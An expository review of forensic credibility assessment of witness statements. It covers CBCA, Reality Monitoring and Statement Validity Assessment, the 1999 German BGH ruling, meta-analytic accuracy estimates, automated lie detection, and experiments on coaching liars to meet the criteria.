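In *The Strategic Meaning of CBCA Criteria From the Perspective of Deceivers*, Maier, Niehaus and colleagues (2018) tested the predictions about what liars want to include. They gave 135 people an online story about a man who is repeatedly late for work and will lose his job unless he gives his boss a convincing explanation. Participants imagined being this man and having to lie. For each criterion, they read a description and an example, such as a spontaneous correction about when the man had been holding a folder. They then rated how including the criterion would affect their credibility, from −2 (weaken it strongly) to +2 (strengthen it strongly).

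Some of the average ratings were:

| Criterion | Group | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Emotions and feelings | Memory | +0.71 |
| Everyday routines | Memory | +0.54 |
| Reproduction of conversations | Memory | 0.00 |
| Sensory impressions | Memory | −0.16 |
| Unexpected complications | Departure from script | −0.34 |
| Superfluous details | Departure from script | −0.96 |
| Unusual details | Departure from script | −0.97 |
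| Admitting lack of memory | Strategy | −0.21 |
| Spontaneous corrections | Strategy | −0.92 |
| Self-deprecation | Strategy | +0.36 |
| Pardoning the perpetrator | Strategy | +0.44 |

Of the 24 criteria that Maier and colleagues analysed, 12 had significantly negative ratings and 6 had significantly positive ones. All five departures from the script were rated negatively, as predicted, and so were seven of the nine strategy criteria. The results for memory were weaker. Only four of the ten memory criteria had significantly positive ratings, and the other six did not differ significantly from zero. Maier and colleagues nevertheless conclude that people see strategic value in most of the memory criteria.

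Participants clearly disliked superfluous details and corrections, but they thought admitting a gap in memory would do little harm, so many liars might be willing to admit one. Maier and colleagues suggest that gaps could even seem helpful when the event happened years ago, because people expect memories to fade.

Self-deprecation and pardoning the perpetrator did not fit the prediction. In an earlier German study, 120 women imagined making a false accusation of rape, and they rated both features as harmful. Criticising yourself may seem likeable when you explain why you were late but dangerous when you accuse someone of a serious crime. The two stories differ in what is at stake and in whether they concern a sexual offence, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference matters.

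Nobody in Maier and colleagues' study told a lie, and people don't always do what they say they would. Participants were also asked to consider how confident they would feel about including each feature, so the ratings may mix what people want to do with what they think they can do. The results still support separating unusual details and complications from ordinary memory details, although the original list groups them all as the same kind of evidence.

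There is also slight evidence that departures from the script are harder to fake. In a study by Hommers, cited by Maier and colleagues, children's invented accounts scored higher overall than their true ones. Three criteria, all from Volbert and Steller's script group, still distinguished true accounts from invented ones: unexpected complications, related external associations and details that the child had not understood.

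### Reality Monitoring

Reality monitoring (RM) began in memory research. In 1981 Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye argued that people acquire memories of real events through perception, so these memories should contain more sights, sounds, smells, tastes and physical sensations, and more information about where things were and when they happened. Imagined events come from the person's own thinking, so memories of them should contain more "cognitive operations", or traces of thought or reasoning. Vrij and colleagues give the example "I must have had my coat on, as it was very cold that night".

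Psychologists later applied this theory to lie detection by assuming that a liar recalls an imagined event. *Strong, but Wrong* (Bogaard, Meijer and colleagues, 2016) describes a set of criteria by Siegfried Sporer that also includes how clear and realistic the statement is. *The role of individual features of memory and impulsiveness* lists another criterion, whether the event can be reconstructed from the account. *Reality Monitoring* (Gancedo, Fariña and colleagues, 2021) pooled the results of earlier studies in a meta-analysis and found that sensory and contextual features distinguish memories of perceived events from those of imagined ones.

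RM and CBCA overlap on time and place but differ in most other respects. RM sorts details by the sense involved, so it covers everything a witness reports seeing or hearing, whereas CBCA counts only certain kinds of content. RM has no criteria for self-blame or admitted gaps, because it isn't designed to measure how speakers present themselves. Unlike CBCA, it includes a criterion that suggests an account was invented.

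The two methods can score the same sentence differently. In the phone theft statement, "No, before six, because the bakery was still open" earns a point in CBCA as a spontaneous correction. Under RM, the reference to time counts as a sign of truth, but the reasoning about the bakery could count as a cognitive operation, which is a sign of invention.

RM's main theoretical weakness is that many liars don't imagine a whole event. The shop assistant could describe a real theft from last year and say it happened yesterday. Her memory would then have the features RM associates with truth, such as real sights and sounds. Vrij and colleagues note that liars tend to give fewer sensory and contextual details even when most of their story is true. This supports the criteria, but RM can't easily explain it.

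Researchers study RM more than CBCA, partly because coders feel comfortable using RM after a few hours of training. Vrij and colleagues know of no practitioners who use RM. CBCA is harder to learn, and experts use it in court as part of a longer procedure.

### One step in a longer assessment

That procedure, called Statement Validity Assessment (SVA), has four stages. An expert first studies the case file, then interviews the witness in a way that encourages a long account without suggesting answers. In the third stage, the expert applies CBCA to the transcript. In the fourth, the expert uses a set of questions called the Validity Checklist to help decide what the result means.

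The fourth stage is needed because a CBCA score depends on more than whether the witness is telling the truth. Older children score higher than younger ones, and a good interview draws out more detail than a poor one. The checklist covers the witness's language and suggestibility, the quality of the interview, possible motives for a false accusation, and how well the statement fits earlier statements and other evidence.

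No agreed number of criteria makes a statement credible. Iffland and colleagues explain that the expert compares the statement with what this particular witness could have invented. So a long, complicated account is strong evidence when it comes from a young child who knows little about the subject, and weaker evidence when it comes from an articulate adult who has been through something similar. Godoy-Cervera and Higueras give the example of a child who was abused in the past and uses those real memories to falsely accuse someone else.

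This flexibility makes SVA fairer to individual witnesses but less consistent. Vrij and colleagues report that Swedish experts sometimes disagreed about how the checklist factors had affected a child's statement. Köhnken told Vrij in 1997 that when two experts disagree in a German criminal case, the checklist is the most likely reason.

In *Statement validity assessment*, Köhnken, Manzanero and Scott (2015) criticise experts who reduce the procedure to CBCA. They argue that a statement can be wrong for several reasons and that each needs its own method. If a child may be too young to testify reliably, the expert should assess the child's development. If the witness may have made an ordinary mistake, the expert should examine the conditions in which the witness saw and remembered the event. If someone may have suggested the story to the witness, the expert has to trace how it first came up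 and how it changed. CBCA is suitable only when the suspected cause is a deliberate lie.

False memories are the clearest example of this limit. A witness with a false memory believes the story, so they have no lie to hide and don't need to invent anything during the interview. Neither reason for expecting fewer criteria applies. Köhnken and colleagues, like the BGH, conclude that the criteria can't separate true accounts from suggested ones.

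### The German rule

In its ruling of 30 July 1999, the BGH required expert reports on credibility to use this kind of hypothesis testing. A court in Ansbach had sentenced a man to six and a half years in prison for sexually abusing his adoptive daughter. The main evidence was the 14-year-old girl's testimony, which a psychologist had judged credible. The defence criticised the psychologist's methods and asked for a second expert, but the court refused.

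The BGH consulted two psychologists, including Steller, and found serious faults in the first report. For example, the psychologist who wrote it had not considered whether the girl might have experienced real abuse but overstated its extent when filling gaps in her memory. The BGH set aside the conviction and sent the case back for a new trial without deciding whether the girl had told the truth.

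According to the ruling, an expert must first assume that the statement is untrue, which the court called the null hypothesis. The expert then lists the realistic ways an untrue statement could have arisen, such as a lie or suggestion by an adult, and tests each one. If the facts fit none of them, the expert rejects the assumption and accepts the statement as true.

Fegert, Gerke and colleagues (2025) argue in *Der Bundesgerichtshof (BGH) ging bei der Bewertung der Treffsicherheit der Glaubhaftigkeitsbegutachtung* that the ruling started from false premises. Their earlier report for Germany's commissioner on child sexual abuse, *Expertise Glaubhaftigkeitsbegutachtung*, also criticised the ruling, which it calls the foundation of German case law to this day. One objection is that people who suffered abuse as children often take the null hypothesis to mean that nobody believes them. Volbert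 and colleagues, who defend the method, accept that the term "null hypothesis" can mislead and that experts don't need it when explaining the procedure to witnesses. But they argue that the approach fits the presumption of innocence, because it guards against accepting a false accusation as true.

The other objection concerns the court's reasoning. The BGH accepted that single criteria are only slightly better than chance, but it held that a conclusion based on all of them can be much stronger because their errors partly cancel out. Fegert and colleagues reply that this describes adding up evidence, whereas testing the null hypothesis works by elimination. If an expert can't rule out suggestion, the statement is still assumed to be untrue, however many criteria it meets. This seems right, and it means that failing to show that a statement is true is different from showing that it is false.

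### Signs of truth, not of lying

Each criterion is a sign that an account is true, but its absence does not show that the speaker lied. The BGH noted that a truthful witness may leave out such features because of fear or gaps in memory. The court also ruled out accepting a statement just because it meets a set number of criteria.

*Sensory information in children's statements of sexual abuse* shows that accounts experts believe often lack some of the criteria. Experts had judged 62 statements credible and 34 not credible. Only 20 of the 62 credible statements contained an unexpected complication, and only 15 contained an unusual detail. A rater who treated either absence as proof of a lie would have rejected most of the statements the experts accepted. Admitted gaps in memory were about equally common in both groups, at 27.4% of credible statements and 26.5% of the others. The credibility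 judgments were the experts' opinions rather than established facts, and the experts may have used some of the same criteria to form them. That would tend to make the criteria look better than they are, which makes the lack of any real difference for admitted gaps more notable.

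## How well do the criteria work on people?

Psychologists test the criteria in experiments and on real cases. In an experiment, the researcher asks some people to describe something that happened to them and others to make up an event, so there is little doubt about who lied. A field study uses statements from real cases, mostly allegations of child sexual abuse, and the researcher usually has to work out afterwards which were true. Several meta-analyses now cover both kinds of study, and in most of them true accounts meet more of the criteria than invented ones. The size of the difference is much less certain.

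### The pooled results

Amado and colleagues pooled 20 publications on speakers aged 2 to 18. True statements had higher total CBCA scores than false ones, with an effect of 0.79 on the same scale as d. Each of the 19 criteria also scored higher in true statements, but for 15 of them the effect was below 0.5. In 2016 Amado's team did the same for adults and found an average effect of only 0.25 per criterion. Scores for self-deprecation and pardoning the perpetrator were practically the same in true and false statements.

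A total score can do better than its parts because some of the errors in the parts cancel out. Suppose k criteria have an average effect of e and an average correlation of r with one another. The effect for their total is then roughly

e × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)r)).

Siegfried Sporer's 1998 study used accounts from 72 officer trainees in Scotland. Half described an overnight military exercise they had been on, and the other half had to describe it convincingly without having been there. Seventeen of the 19 criteria appeared in at least one account, with an average effect of 0.28 and an average correlation between criteria of 0.13. The formula predicts a total effect of 0.65, and the actual effect was 0.78. Adding up the criteria would have helped less if they had overlapped more, since an average correlation of 0.5 would lower the predicted total to 0.38.

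The most widely cited figure comes from Oberlader, Naefgen and colleagues (2016), in *Validity of Content-Based Techniques to Distinguish True and Fabricated Statements*. They pooled 56 studies of CBCA and RM in English and German and reported an effect size of 1.03, with no significant difference between the two methods. They later noticed that they had entered one study twice. Their 2019 correction gives d = 1.01 for the remaining 55 studies (95% confidence interval 0.77 to 1.25), or 0.98 as Hedges' g, which adjusts d for small samples.

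The duplicated study shows how such an average can come out too high. Women in the study either described giving birth or invented a birth after a week of preparation with brochures from doctors' surgeries. The researchers combined 18 criteria in a statistical formula that sorted all 30 accounts correctly, which produced an effect of 3.66, the largest in the meta-analysis. But a formula with 18 criteria can fit 30 accounts by using accidental differences between them, and nobody tested it on new accounts. The average effect of the single criteria was 1.22, and another method of calculation gave an even lower figure. The correction removed only one of the study's two entries, so the inflated result stayed in the meta-analysis.

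Oberlader and colleagues also found that statistical formulas separated true from invented statements better than simple totals did, though some of that advantage may come from the same overfitting. They found that the full list of CBCA criteria beat any shortened list, which is easier to accept because we would expect it from the formula for totals.

Publication bias is a further problem. If journals mostly print studies that find a difference, the pooled result will be too high. In earlier simulations with a biased set of studies, the usual methods found an effect that did not exist up to 100% of the time. Oberlader, Quinten and colleagues (2021), in *Validity of content-based techniques for credibility assessment*, therefore reanalysed the evidence, now 71 studies, with several methods meant to correct for bias. Oberlader (2019), in *Meta-Analyses on the Validity of Verbal Tools for Credibility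 Assessment*, reports that the results ranged from no effect to a large one, depending on the method. Only one method had performed well under conditions the team set in advance, and it gave a "moderate to large" effect. The studies varied too much for a more precise estimate.

By the usual convention, an effect size of 0.5 is moderate and 0.8 is large. An effect size of 1.01 is reasonable to use in calculations, but it is towards the optimistic end of what the evidence supports.

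### Real cases and the problem of knowing the truth

Field studies matter because a witness in a criminal case has more at stake than anyone in a laboratory. Field studies also tend to give larger effects. According to Oberlader and colleagues' 2016 paper, Amado's team found that 65% of true statements met more criteria than invented ones in laboratory studies, compared with 97% in field studies.

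That 97% is hard to trust because researchers often have weak evidence of which statements were true. Many rely on confessions, but Oberlader and colleagues point out that a suspect has more reason to confess when the accusation is detailed and convincing than when it is vague. Sorting cases by confession will then put detailed statements in the "true" group even if detail has nothing to do with truth.

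Worse, some researchers have let the experts who applied the criteria also decide which statements were true. An analysis of 138 expert reports from Munich suggests how much this could distort the results. The experts found an average of 10.0 criteria in the statements they believed and 2.5 in the others, an effect size of 3.45. The researchers were studying how experts reach their opinions and did not present this as a test of accuracy. If it were read as one, CBCA would seem almost infallible.

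Other errors make the difference look smaller than it is. Real abuse often leaves no physical evidence, so some true statements end up in the "unconfirmed" group.

Sporer, Hauch and colleagues (2025) tried to deal with this in *A Meta-Analysis of Field Studies on Criteria-Based Content Analysis* by accepting only field studies with strict evidence of the truth. They found that individual criteria had much larger effects than most signs of lying in earlier meta-analyses. Effects were similar for abuse allegations and other personal events, but varied with the share of true statements in each study.

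Few methodologically sound field studies exist, so their estimates for the total score are imprecise. Six studies of abuse cases give an average effect of 0.53 per criterion and 1.08 for the total score, with a confidence interval for the total from 0.42 to 1.75. Six field experiments on events such as births and traffic accidents give 0.57 per criterion and 1.03 for the total, with an interval for the total from 0.21 to 1.85. These results make it unlikely that the criteria work only in laboratories, but they give only a rough idea of how well the criteria work.

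### What an effect of 1.01 means for one statement

If the scores for true and invented statements again follow bell curves of equal width, an effect size of 1.01 gives an AUC of 0.76. A cut-off halfway between the two averages is 0.505 standard deviations from each, so 69% of true statements and 69% of invented ones fall on the correct side.

Now take 1,000 statements, of which 100 are false. The cut-off can go elsewhere, depending on which mistake is worse:

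| Cut-off | False statements flagged (of 100) | True statements flagged (of 900) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags 1% of true statements | 9 | 9 | 51% |
| Flags 10% of true statements | 39 | 90 | 30% |
| Halfway between the averages | 69 | 276 | 20% |
| Catches 95% of false statements | 95 | 664 | 13% |

At the halfway point, four out of five flagged statements are true. About 5% of the statements that pass are false, compared with 10% of all statements. No cut-off flags most of the lies and also passes most of the true statements.

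Brennen and Magnussen (2022), in *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues*, take nearly the same figures from Oberlader and colleagues' work. Catching 95% of lies would mean rejecting 75% of true statements, and limiting false alarms to 1% would mean catching fewer than 9% of lies. Brennen and Magnussen think these figures alone should make courts very cautious.

Oberlader and colleagues defended the use of the criteria by comparing them with eyewitness identification. They argued that people's ability to recognise faces has a similar effect size and that courts accept such evidence. They added that no other method of judging statements is demonstrably better. Brennen and Magnussen reply that identification of unfamiliar faces has played a large part in miscarriages of justice in the United States, so it is a poor standard to aim for. Their objection to the comparison is convincing, but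 a court with two conflicting statements and no other evidence still has to decide, and people who judge without any method are right only slightly more often than chance.

Experts using SVA never rely on the CBCA score alone, but the later steps seem to help only a little. *Sensory information in children's statements of sexual abuse* puts CBCA's accuracy at about 75% and cites research in which the Validity Checklist raised it slightly, but not above 80%.

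Courts may give the result more weight than that. Amado and colleagues cite an analysis of Spanish judgments in cases with an SVA report. Courts convicted in 93.3% of the cases where the report supported the witness and acquitted in all the cases where it didn't. Other evidence may have supported the same verdicts, so the reports did not necessarily cause them.

### Why raters do worse than the scores suggest

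The 69% figure holds only if someone adds up the criteria correctly and applies the best possible cut-off, but there is no agreed cut-off. Amado and colleagues list several proposals. One requires a statement to meet any three criteria, another requires seven, and others require the first five plus two more, or the first three plus four more. They conclude that none has rigorous support. The invented statement about the stolen phone, with its twelve criteria, would pass all of these rules.

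Raters who rely on their own judgment can be much less accurate than a formula. In Sporer's study of officer trainees, a rater who had read the main articles on CBCA and done a short training accepted 91.7% of the true accounts but recognised only 27.8% of the invented ones. She was right 59.7% of the time overall, while two untrained raters averaged 58.3%. Since every CBCA criterion is a sign of truth, a rater who searches for them will usually find some and may believe the speaker too readily.

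A statistical formula based on her ratings did better. It classified 81.9% of the accounts correctly, or 72.2% when each account was classified by a formula calculated without it. Brennen and Magnussen cite an estimate that researchers overstate accuracy by about 12 percentage points when they mistake the best formula's accuracy for people's accuracy. Subtracting this from the usual 70% leaves 58%, very close to the result of the trainee study.

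Better training seems to raise that figure. In 2001 Niehaus compared children who had been in traffic accidents with children who had to invent one. Two intensively trained raters recognised 67.5% of the true accounts and 77.5% of the invented ones, while untrained raters recognised 67.5% and 50%. A similar but much smaller Austrian study had disappointing results, perhaps because its raters had less training.

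Even these figures may be too high for real use. Brennen and Magnussen point out that a rater in an experiment reads many statements about the same kind of event and learns what counts as long or detailed for that set. An investigator usually has one statement and nothing to compare it with. They suggest checking this by looking only at each rater's first decision, which would take little work because the data already exist.

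#### Do raters agree with one another?

*Can credibility criteria be assessed reliably?* (Hauch, Sporer and colleagues, 2017) pooled 82 tests of agreement between CBCA raters. Agreement was acceptable for most criteria on most measures, but not on Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance. Results varied a lot between studies and depended partly on how intensively the raters had trained. Hauch's dissertation, *Meta-analyses on the detection of deception with linguistic and verbal content cues*, draws on 52 English and 22 German studies and describes agreement as high.

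The choice of agreement measure matters a lot for rare criteria. In the Geneva study of sensory details in children's statements, experts found that the child pardoned the perpetrator in 8 of 96 statements. Two raters who ticked that criterion at random, at the same rate, would still agree on 85% of the statements.

Kappa can also be estimated for the experts' final opinions in Geneva. Two experts first judged each child's credibility separately and agreed in 78% of cases. If each believed about as many children as they eventually did together (62 of 96), they would agree 54% of the time by chance. Kappa is then (0.78 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.52, which is roughly halfway from chance to perfect agreement. When a child's case depends on the report, the court's choice of expert could matter a great deal.

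### What else raises a score

Older children meet more criteria, so their accounts can seem more honest simply because of their age. In a 2011 field study by Roma and colleagues, the children in confirmed cases were significantly older than those in unconfirmed cases, so age may explain part of the difference in their scores. Verbal and social skills also matter. Oberlader and colleagues cite an experiment in which how well people lied varied with their social skills.

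The length of a statement may be the simplest influence, since a longer statement has more room to meet every criterion. Four of the field experiments reported word counts: the studies of births, accidents and the military exercise, and a 1999 study in which Schubert asked young Germans about driving tests.

| Event | Words in true accounts | Words in invented accounts | Average effect per criterion |
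|---|---|---|---|
| Giving birth | 2,388 | 1,292 | 1.22 |
| Traffic accident (children) | 1,003 | 435 | 0.68 |
| Driving test | 584 | 451 | 0.65 |
| Military exercise | 1,055 | 894 | 0.28 |

The criteria worked best where true accounts were much longer than invented ones, and worst where the lengths were similar. Four studies can't establish a rule, particularly as they used different sets of criteria. Length may still be a valid sign, because people who have lived through something usually have more to tell. But counting words could probably detect some of what trained raters do.

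#### Familiar events

Liars do not always have to invent much. Someone who has been to hospital several times can easily describe a visit that never took place. Oberlader and colleagues cite experiments by Blandón-Gitlin, Vrij and others in which familiarity with an event affected CBCA scores more than whether the account was true. A truthful person in an unfamiliar situation could therefore score lower than a liar in a familiar one, which is a serious problem for any method that relies on invention being difficult.

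The effect of familiarity isn't always that strong. In Schubert's study, 25 people each described one real and one made-up driving test, so all of them knew what a driving test was like. Only 32% said they had invented the false one freely, and the rest had borrowed from friends, relatives or the media. The true accounts still scored 16.3 on average across seven criteria, compared with 8.9 for the false ones.

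Niehaus made the task harder by adding children who retold another child's accident, including some who had been in a different accident themselves. Even using every criterion, a statistical formula recognised 88.3% of all the untrue accounts but only 62.5% of the true ones. It was right 81.9% of the time overall, but calling every account untrue would have scored 75%, because three quarters of them were untrue.

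An expert using SVA should allow for the witness's past experience when judging what the witness could have invented, but the statement may not reveal that experience.

#### False memories

The large pooled effects mostly concern accounts that people deliberately made up, so they give no reason to trust the criteria with false memories that a witness sincerely believes. An expert may still be able to trace the suggestion that led to a false memory by examining the history of the accusation, but a reader who has only the text can't.

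False memories can also distort measurements of how well the criteria work. Oberlader and colleagues warn that field researchers may unknowingly class an account produced by suggestion as a true statement or as a lie. A detailed false memory makes the criteria look better than they are if it is counted as a true statement, and worse if it is counted as a lie.

### Can software do better?

Software could remove the disagreement between raters, since a program that counts words gives the same text the same score every time. It can also look for patterns that psychologists have not listed. Loconte, Battaglini and Pietrini, in *Detecting Deception Through Linguistic Cues*, compared both approaches on 32 genuine and 30 deceptive accounts. Lay judges were right 54.7% of the time and experts 59.4%. Programs that used only RM criteria did not do significantly better. Adding features that reflect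 the mental effort of lying brought accuracy to 69.4%, and features that the software extracted itself brought it to 77.3%. The difference between those last two figures is only about five of the 62 accounts.

*A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026), a much larger review, found similar results. It reviews 25 years of research on programs that detect human lies in text. The researchers found 289 reports covering 6,136 models and could pool 3,653 of the models. Average accuracy was 74.4% when half of the statements were false, or a d of about 1.3 on the bell-curve assumption. If one statement in ten were false, precision would rise from 20% to only 24%.

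The programs also did poorly when the numbers of truths and lies were unequal. When 90% of the statements belonged to one group, the programs averaged 83.6% accuracy, below the 90% they would have reached by putting every statement in the larger group.

Loconte and colleagues compare their average with the roughly 70% that earlier meta-analyses give for CBCA and RM, and the 71% for interviews designed to make lying more demanding. They suggest that verbal lie detection has a ceiling of 70–75%, because such different methods produce similar figures.

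That reading is plausible, but an average is not an upper limit, and the figures agree less closely than they seem to. Researchers have often tested manual methods on the same statements they used to tune them, which inflates their measured accuracy. They tested most of the automated models on statements left out of training, though usually from the same dataset. On a different dataset, predicted accuracy fell by 4.7 points.

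Some datasets also let a program do well without learning anything about lying. A quarter of the reports used a collection of hotel reviews in which the genuine ones came from TripAdvisor and the fake ones from paid online workers, so a program can tell them apart by learning how the two groups write. Only 12.46% of reports used tasks where researchers could fully check what was true, such as describing an object or a video.

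The most relevant figure for witness statements may be the 62.0% accuracy that Loconte and colleagues' statistical model predicts for in-person experiments, compared with 80.5% for online ones. The in-person estimate is very uncertain, with an interval from 45.4% to 75.6%. The same model predicts 12.8% for one group of datasets with unreliable labels, far below guessing, and Loconte and colleagues warn that it can't fully separate the effect of the labels from that of the data source. Comparisons between types of data are therefore only rough indications.

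The review is good evidence that more powerful language models had brought little benefit by the time it was done. Models trained specifically for the task did 3.5 points better than simpler statistical methods, while large language models, which researchers mostly just prompted for an answer, did 1.2 points worse. But the literature search ended in March 2025, and AI has advanced a great deal since then, so the review is weaker evidence about current models, especially any trained on many kinds of lies, as Loconte and colleagues recommend.

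#### Lies without an invented event

The most pessimistic argument is that text contains hardly any general signs of lying for a better model to find. In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025) tested this by asking people to write arguments for a given claim and to report whether they believed it. An argument counted as deceptive if the writer did not believe the claim, even if the claim was correct. In two of the three collections, participants reported their belief both before and after writing, because arguing for a claim can change a person's mind.

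The usual linguistic signs of lying had almost no relation to whether the writer was being deceptive. On other collections of lies, some signs worked weakly, but which ones worked varied between collections. Models that performed well on those older collections fell to near chance on the new ones. Large language models tended to call most texts truthful, and larger models were no less biased. Asking them to reason step by step shifted the bias towards calling texts deceptive. When the models explained their mistakes, their explanations often treated a factually correct text as an honest one.

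Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that earlier successes mostly came from quirks of the datasets. Their results support this for insincere arguments but don't refute CBCA or RM, which apply to accounts of events. Someone who argues for a claim they don't believe has no event to make up and can use the same facts as a sincere person. In the field experiments, true and invented accounts differed a lot for births but only a little for a night of military training.

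## What happens when a liar knows the criteria?

Several criteria depend on liars' mistaken beliefs about what sounds honest. A liar who leaves out corrections because they seem suspicious can easily add some after learning that experts count them as a sign of truth. Psychologists call this kind of instruction coaching, which is different from preparing the story. Studying brochures for a week gave the women who invented a birth plenty of material, but it didn't teach them which features a rater would look for.

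### The coaching experiments

*Effect of Informing Liars About Criteria-Based Content Analysis* (Vrij, Kneller and Mann, 2000) describes an early experiment in which 45 people gave accounts of a video. Truth tellers had just watched it. Uninformed liars had only an outline of the content and had to pretend they had seen it. Informed liars also had to pretend, but learned about CBCA first. The informed liars scored about as high as the truth tellers and significantly higher than the uninformed liars. A British CBCA expert judged most of the informed liars' statements to be truthful.

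The sample is too small to show that coaching closed the gap completely. With about 15 people in each group, a test would miss a real difference of d = 0.5 roughly three times in four. The expert's mistakes are also weak evidence on their own, because trained raters accept many uncoached lies too. The firmest result is the difference between coached and uncoached liars.

In *Will the truth come out?*, Vrij, Akehurst and colleagues (2002) staged an event and had children aged 5–6, 10–11 and 14–15, as well as undergraduates, tell the truth or lie about who had wiped information off a blackboard. Liars who knew about CBCA again scored higher than those who didn't. The researchers had to abandon the full coaching for the youngest children because some clearly didn't understand the instructions.

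*Let Me Inform You How to Tell a Convincing Story*, a follow-up by Vrij, Akehurst and colleagues with 180 participants, gives the most detailed scores. Truth tellers played the board game Connect 4 with the experimenter while a visitor came in and wiped some formulas off the blackboard. Most liars played no game and saw no visitor. The experimenter told them that she had wiped the blackboard herself and asked them to pretend that a visitor had done it during a game. Participants expected money or a present if they convinced an interviewer.

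Everyone received at least "light coaching", which was advice to describe what happened in lots of detail. About half also received "heavy coaching", which took less than ten minutes. The experimenter told them to include:

- plenty of details
- how people reacted to each other
- what people said
- something unexpected
- their own feelings
- the visitor's feelings

They then practised the story, and she prompted them for anything they had left out. Finally, she told them they could admit to forgetting small things and correct themselves. Truth tellers received similar advice about describing the real event. Children aged 6 to 8 learned only the first three items.

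Raters recorded whether each of 15 CBCA criteria was present, and other raters did the same for five RM criteria. The average scores were:

| Score | Coaching | Truth tellers | Liars | Effect size d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBCA (0–15) | Light | 6.50 | 5.80 | 0.5 |
| CBCA (0–15) | Heavy | about 6.96 | about 6.58 | about 0.2 |
| RM (0–5) | Light | 3.95 | 2.65 | 1.5 |
| RM (0–5) | Heavy | 3.60 | 2.95 | 0.7 |

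The two approximate averages are estimated from the overall scores, assuming that half of each group received heavy coaching. The effect sizes are also calculated from the published statistics.

The CBCA gap between truth tellers and liars was significant after light coaching but not after heavy coaching. A direct test found no significant change in the gap, partly because coaching also raised the truth tellers' scores, so these results don't show that heavy coaching removed it.

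Outside the laboratory, an honest witness is unlikely to get the same coaching as a liar, so it is more realistic to compare heavily coached liars, who scored about 6.58, with lightly coached truth tellers, who scored 6.50. CBCA could not have distinguished those two groups.

Heavy coaching covered up to eight criteria but raised the liars' scores by only about 0.8 points, which was enough to close the original gap of 0.7 points. The standard deviation was roughly 1.5 points, so each additional criterion that liars meet reduces d by about 0.67. At that rate, even the pooled effect of 1.01 would disappear if liars met an average of one and a half more criteria.

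RM held up better. The gap between truth tellers' and liars' scores halved, from 1.30 points to 0.65, but remained significant. Slightly more than half of that change was because truth tellers scored lower. Perhaps the advice to describe feelings and reactions led them to include more reasoning, which counts as a sign of invention in RM. Heavily coached liars still scored one point below lightly coached truth tellers, a d of about 1.2. But the liars had learned the CBCA criteria, so this doesn't show how well RM would work against liars who had learned the RM criteria.

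Overlapping teams led by Aldert Vrij ran all three experiments, and the stakes were low in each. The results are good evidence that people can raise their CBCA scores after brief instruction, but only a rough guide to how much accuracy a real assessment would lose.

### Coaching children

In the follow-up, coaching made no difference to the youngest children:

| Age group | Average CBCA score, light coaching | Average CBCA score, heavy coaching |
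|---|---|---|
| 6–8 | 5.29 | 5.31 |
| 11–12 | 5.63 | 6.94 |
| 14–15 | 6.36 | 7.13 |
| Undergraduates | 6.86 | 7.64 |

These averages combine liars and truth tellers. The result for the youngest group is mildly reassuring, because CBCA began as a method for assessing children's testimony. But these children learned fewer criteria in a short session, and Vrij and colleagues accept that longer training might work.

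A parent who wants a child to lie would probably rehearse the story with the child for days without mentioning any criteria. Warren, Bakhtiar and colleagues tested the effect of this kind of coaching in *Adults' detection of deception in children* (2015). Of the 96 children in the study, half described a real injury that had needed hospital treatment and half described an invented one. Parents had coached half of each group over the previous four days. The 1,074 undergraduates who read the transcripts could detect the lies of 5- to 7-year-olds whether or not a parent had coached them.

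In an earlier, less encouraging experiment on parental coaching, adults judged 74% of the coached lies to be true but did no better than chance on true accounts, so the coached lies were more convincing than the truth. Neither experiment tested CBCA, since the judges were ordinary readers, but the results suggest that a liar can benefit from help without knowing how anyone will assess the story.

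### Which criteria can a liar add?

Some criteria take almost no skill to fake, since anyone can say "I don't remember" or correct a minor point. Participants in Maier and colleagues' survey expected that visibly trying to remember would hurt a speaker's credibility almost as much as corrections would, and gave it an average rating of −0.85. This expectation is the only thing that stops a liar from using these features, and coaching removes it.

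These strategy criteria distinguish true statements from false ones less well than the CBCA criteria that depend on memory. In Vrij and colleagues' 2022 review, the strategy criteria have an average effect size of 0.13 in adults and 0.19 in children, compared with 0.29 and 0.42 for the memory criteria. A coached liar can therefore gain points on the strategy criteria, but must also supply convincing content to fully match a truthful witness.

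A coach can help with content too. In the blackboard study, the experimenter suggested to liars that they pretend to have dropped some game pieces on the floor. That is an unexpected complication, one of the features liars are supposed to find hard to invent. Quoted conversation is also easy to add once someone asks, "What might the visitor have said?"

Unusual details and related external associations were much rarer, each appearing in fewer than 8% of the statements, and self-deprecation never appeared. The coaching covered none of these three features, so their rarity doesn't show that coached liars tried and failed to produce them. Truth tellers seldom produced them either.

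Verbal and social skill may affect how well a liar can supply the content. In the blackboard study, liars with more social anxiety tended to have lower CBCA scores (a correlation of −0.39), and liars more skilled at influencing others tended to have higher ones (0.29). Among truth tellers, the correlation between anxiety and scores was close to zero. These correlations are with scores in general, not with the benefit of coaching, but they suggest that the same instructions will help some liars more than others.

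### Does coaching matter in practice?

Defenders of CBCA can reply that few witnesses know the criteria, in which case coaching reduces overall accuracy only a little. The cut-off from the previous section flags 69% of invented statements and 31% of true ones. If coached liars score exactly like truth tellers and one liar in ten has been coached, the share of lies flagged falls only from 69% to about 65%. If every liar has been coached, it falls to 31%, the same as for true statements, and the method is useless.

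The experiments don't measure how common coaching is, and liars in the most serious cases may be the most likely to seek it. The criteria are public, and a short briefing was enough to coach participants aged 11 and over. Brennen and Magnussen expect the same problem with a related interview method, Assessment Criteria Indicative of Deception, because reasonably sophisticated suspects could learn its criteria.

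Another reply is that specialists also use the Validity Checklist to consider whether someone has influenced the witness. The expert in the 2000 experiment had no real case history to investigate, so the failure did not come from a fair test of the full procedure.

Evidence from Swedish courts is more relevant. Vrij and colleagues cite a review by Gumpert and Lindblad, who found that experts sometimes acknowledged outside influences on a statement but never concluded that these alone could explain a high score. The experts generally treated high-quality statements as accounts of real experience. Checking for coaching can't protect a court if the expert always trusts a high score, whatever the check finds.

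It is also possible that coaching works only on the easier criteria. Hommers's study of children gives this some support, but one of the three criteria that held up against coaching, unexpected complications, is doubtful because a coach can suggest one. The other two are details the child has not understood and related external associations. In the blackboard study, Vrij's team did not score details the child has not understood, and the two raters barely agreed on related external associations, with a correlation of 0.11. For unusual details, another feature liars dislike, the correlation was 0.09.

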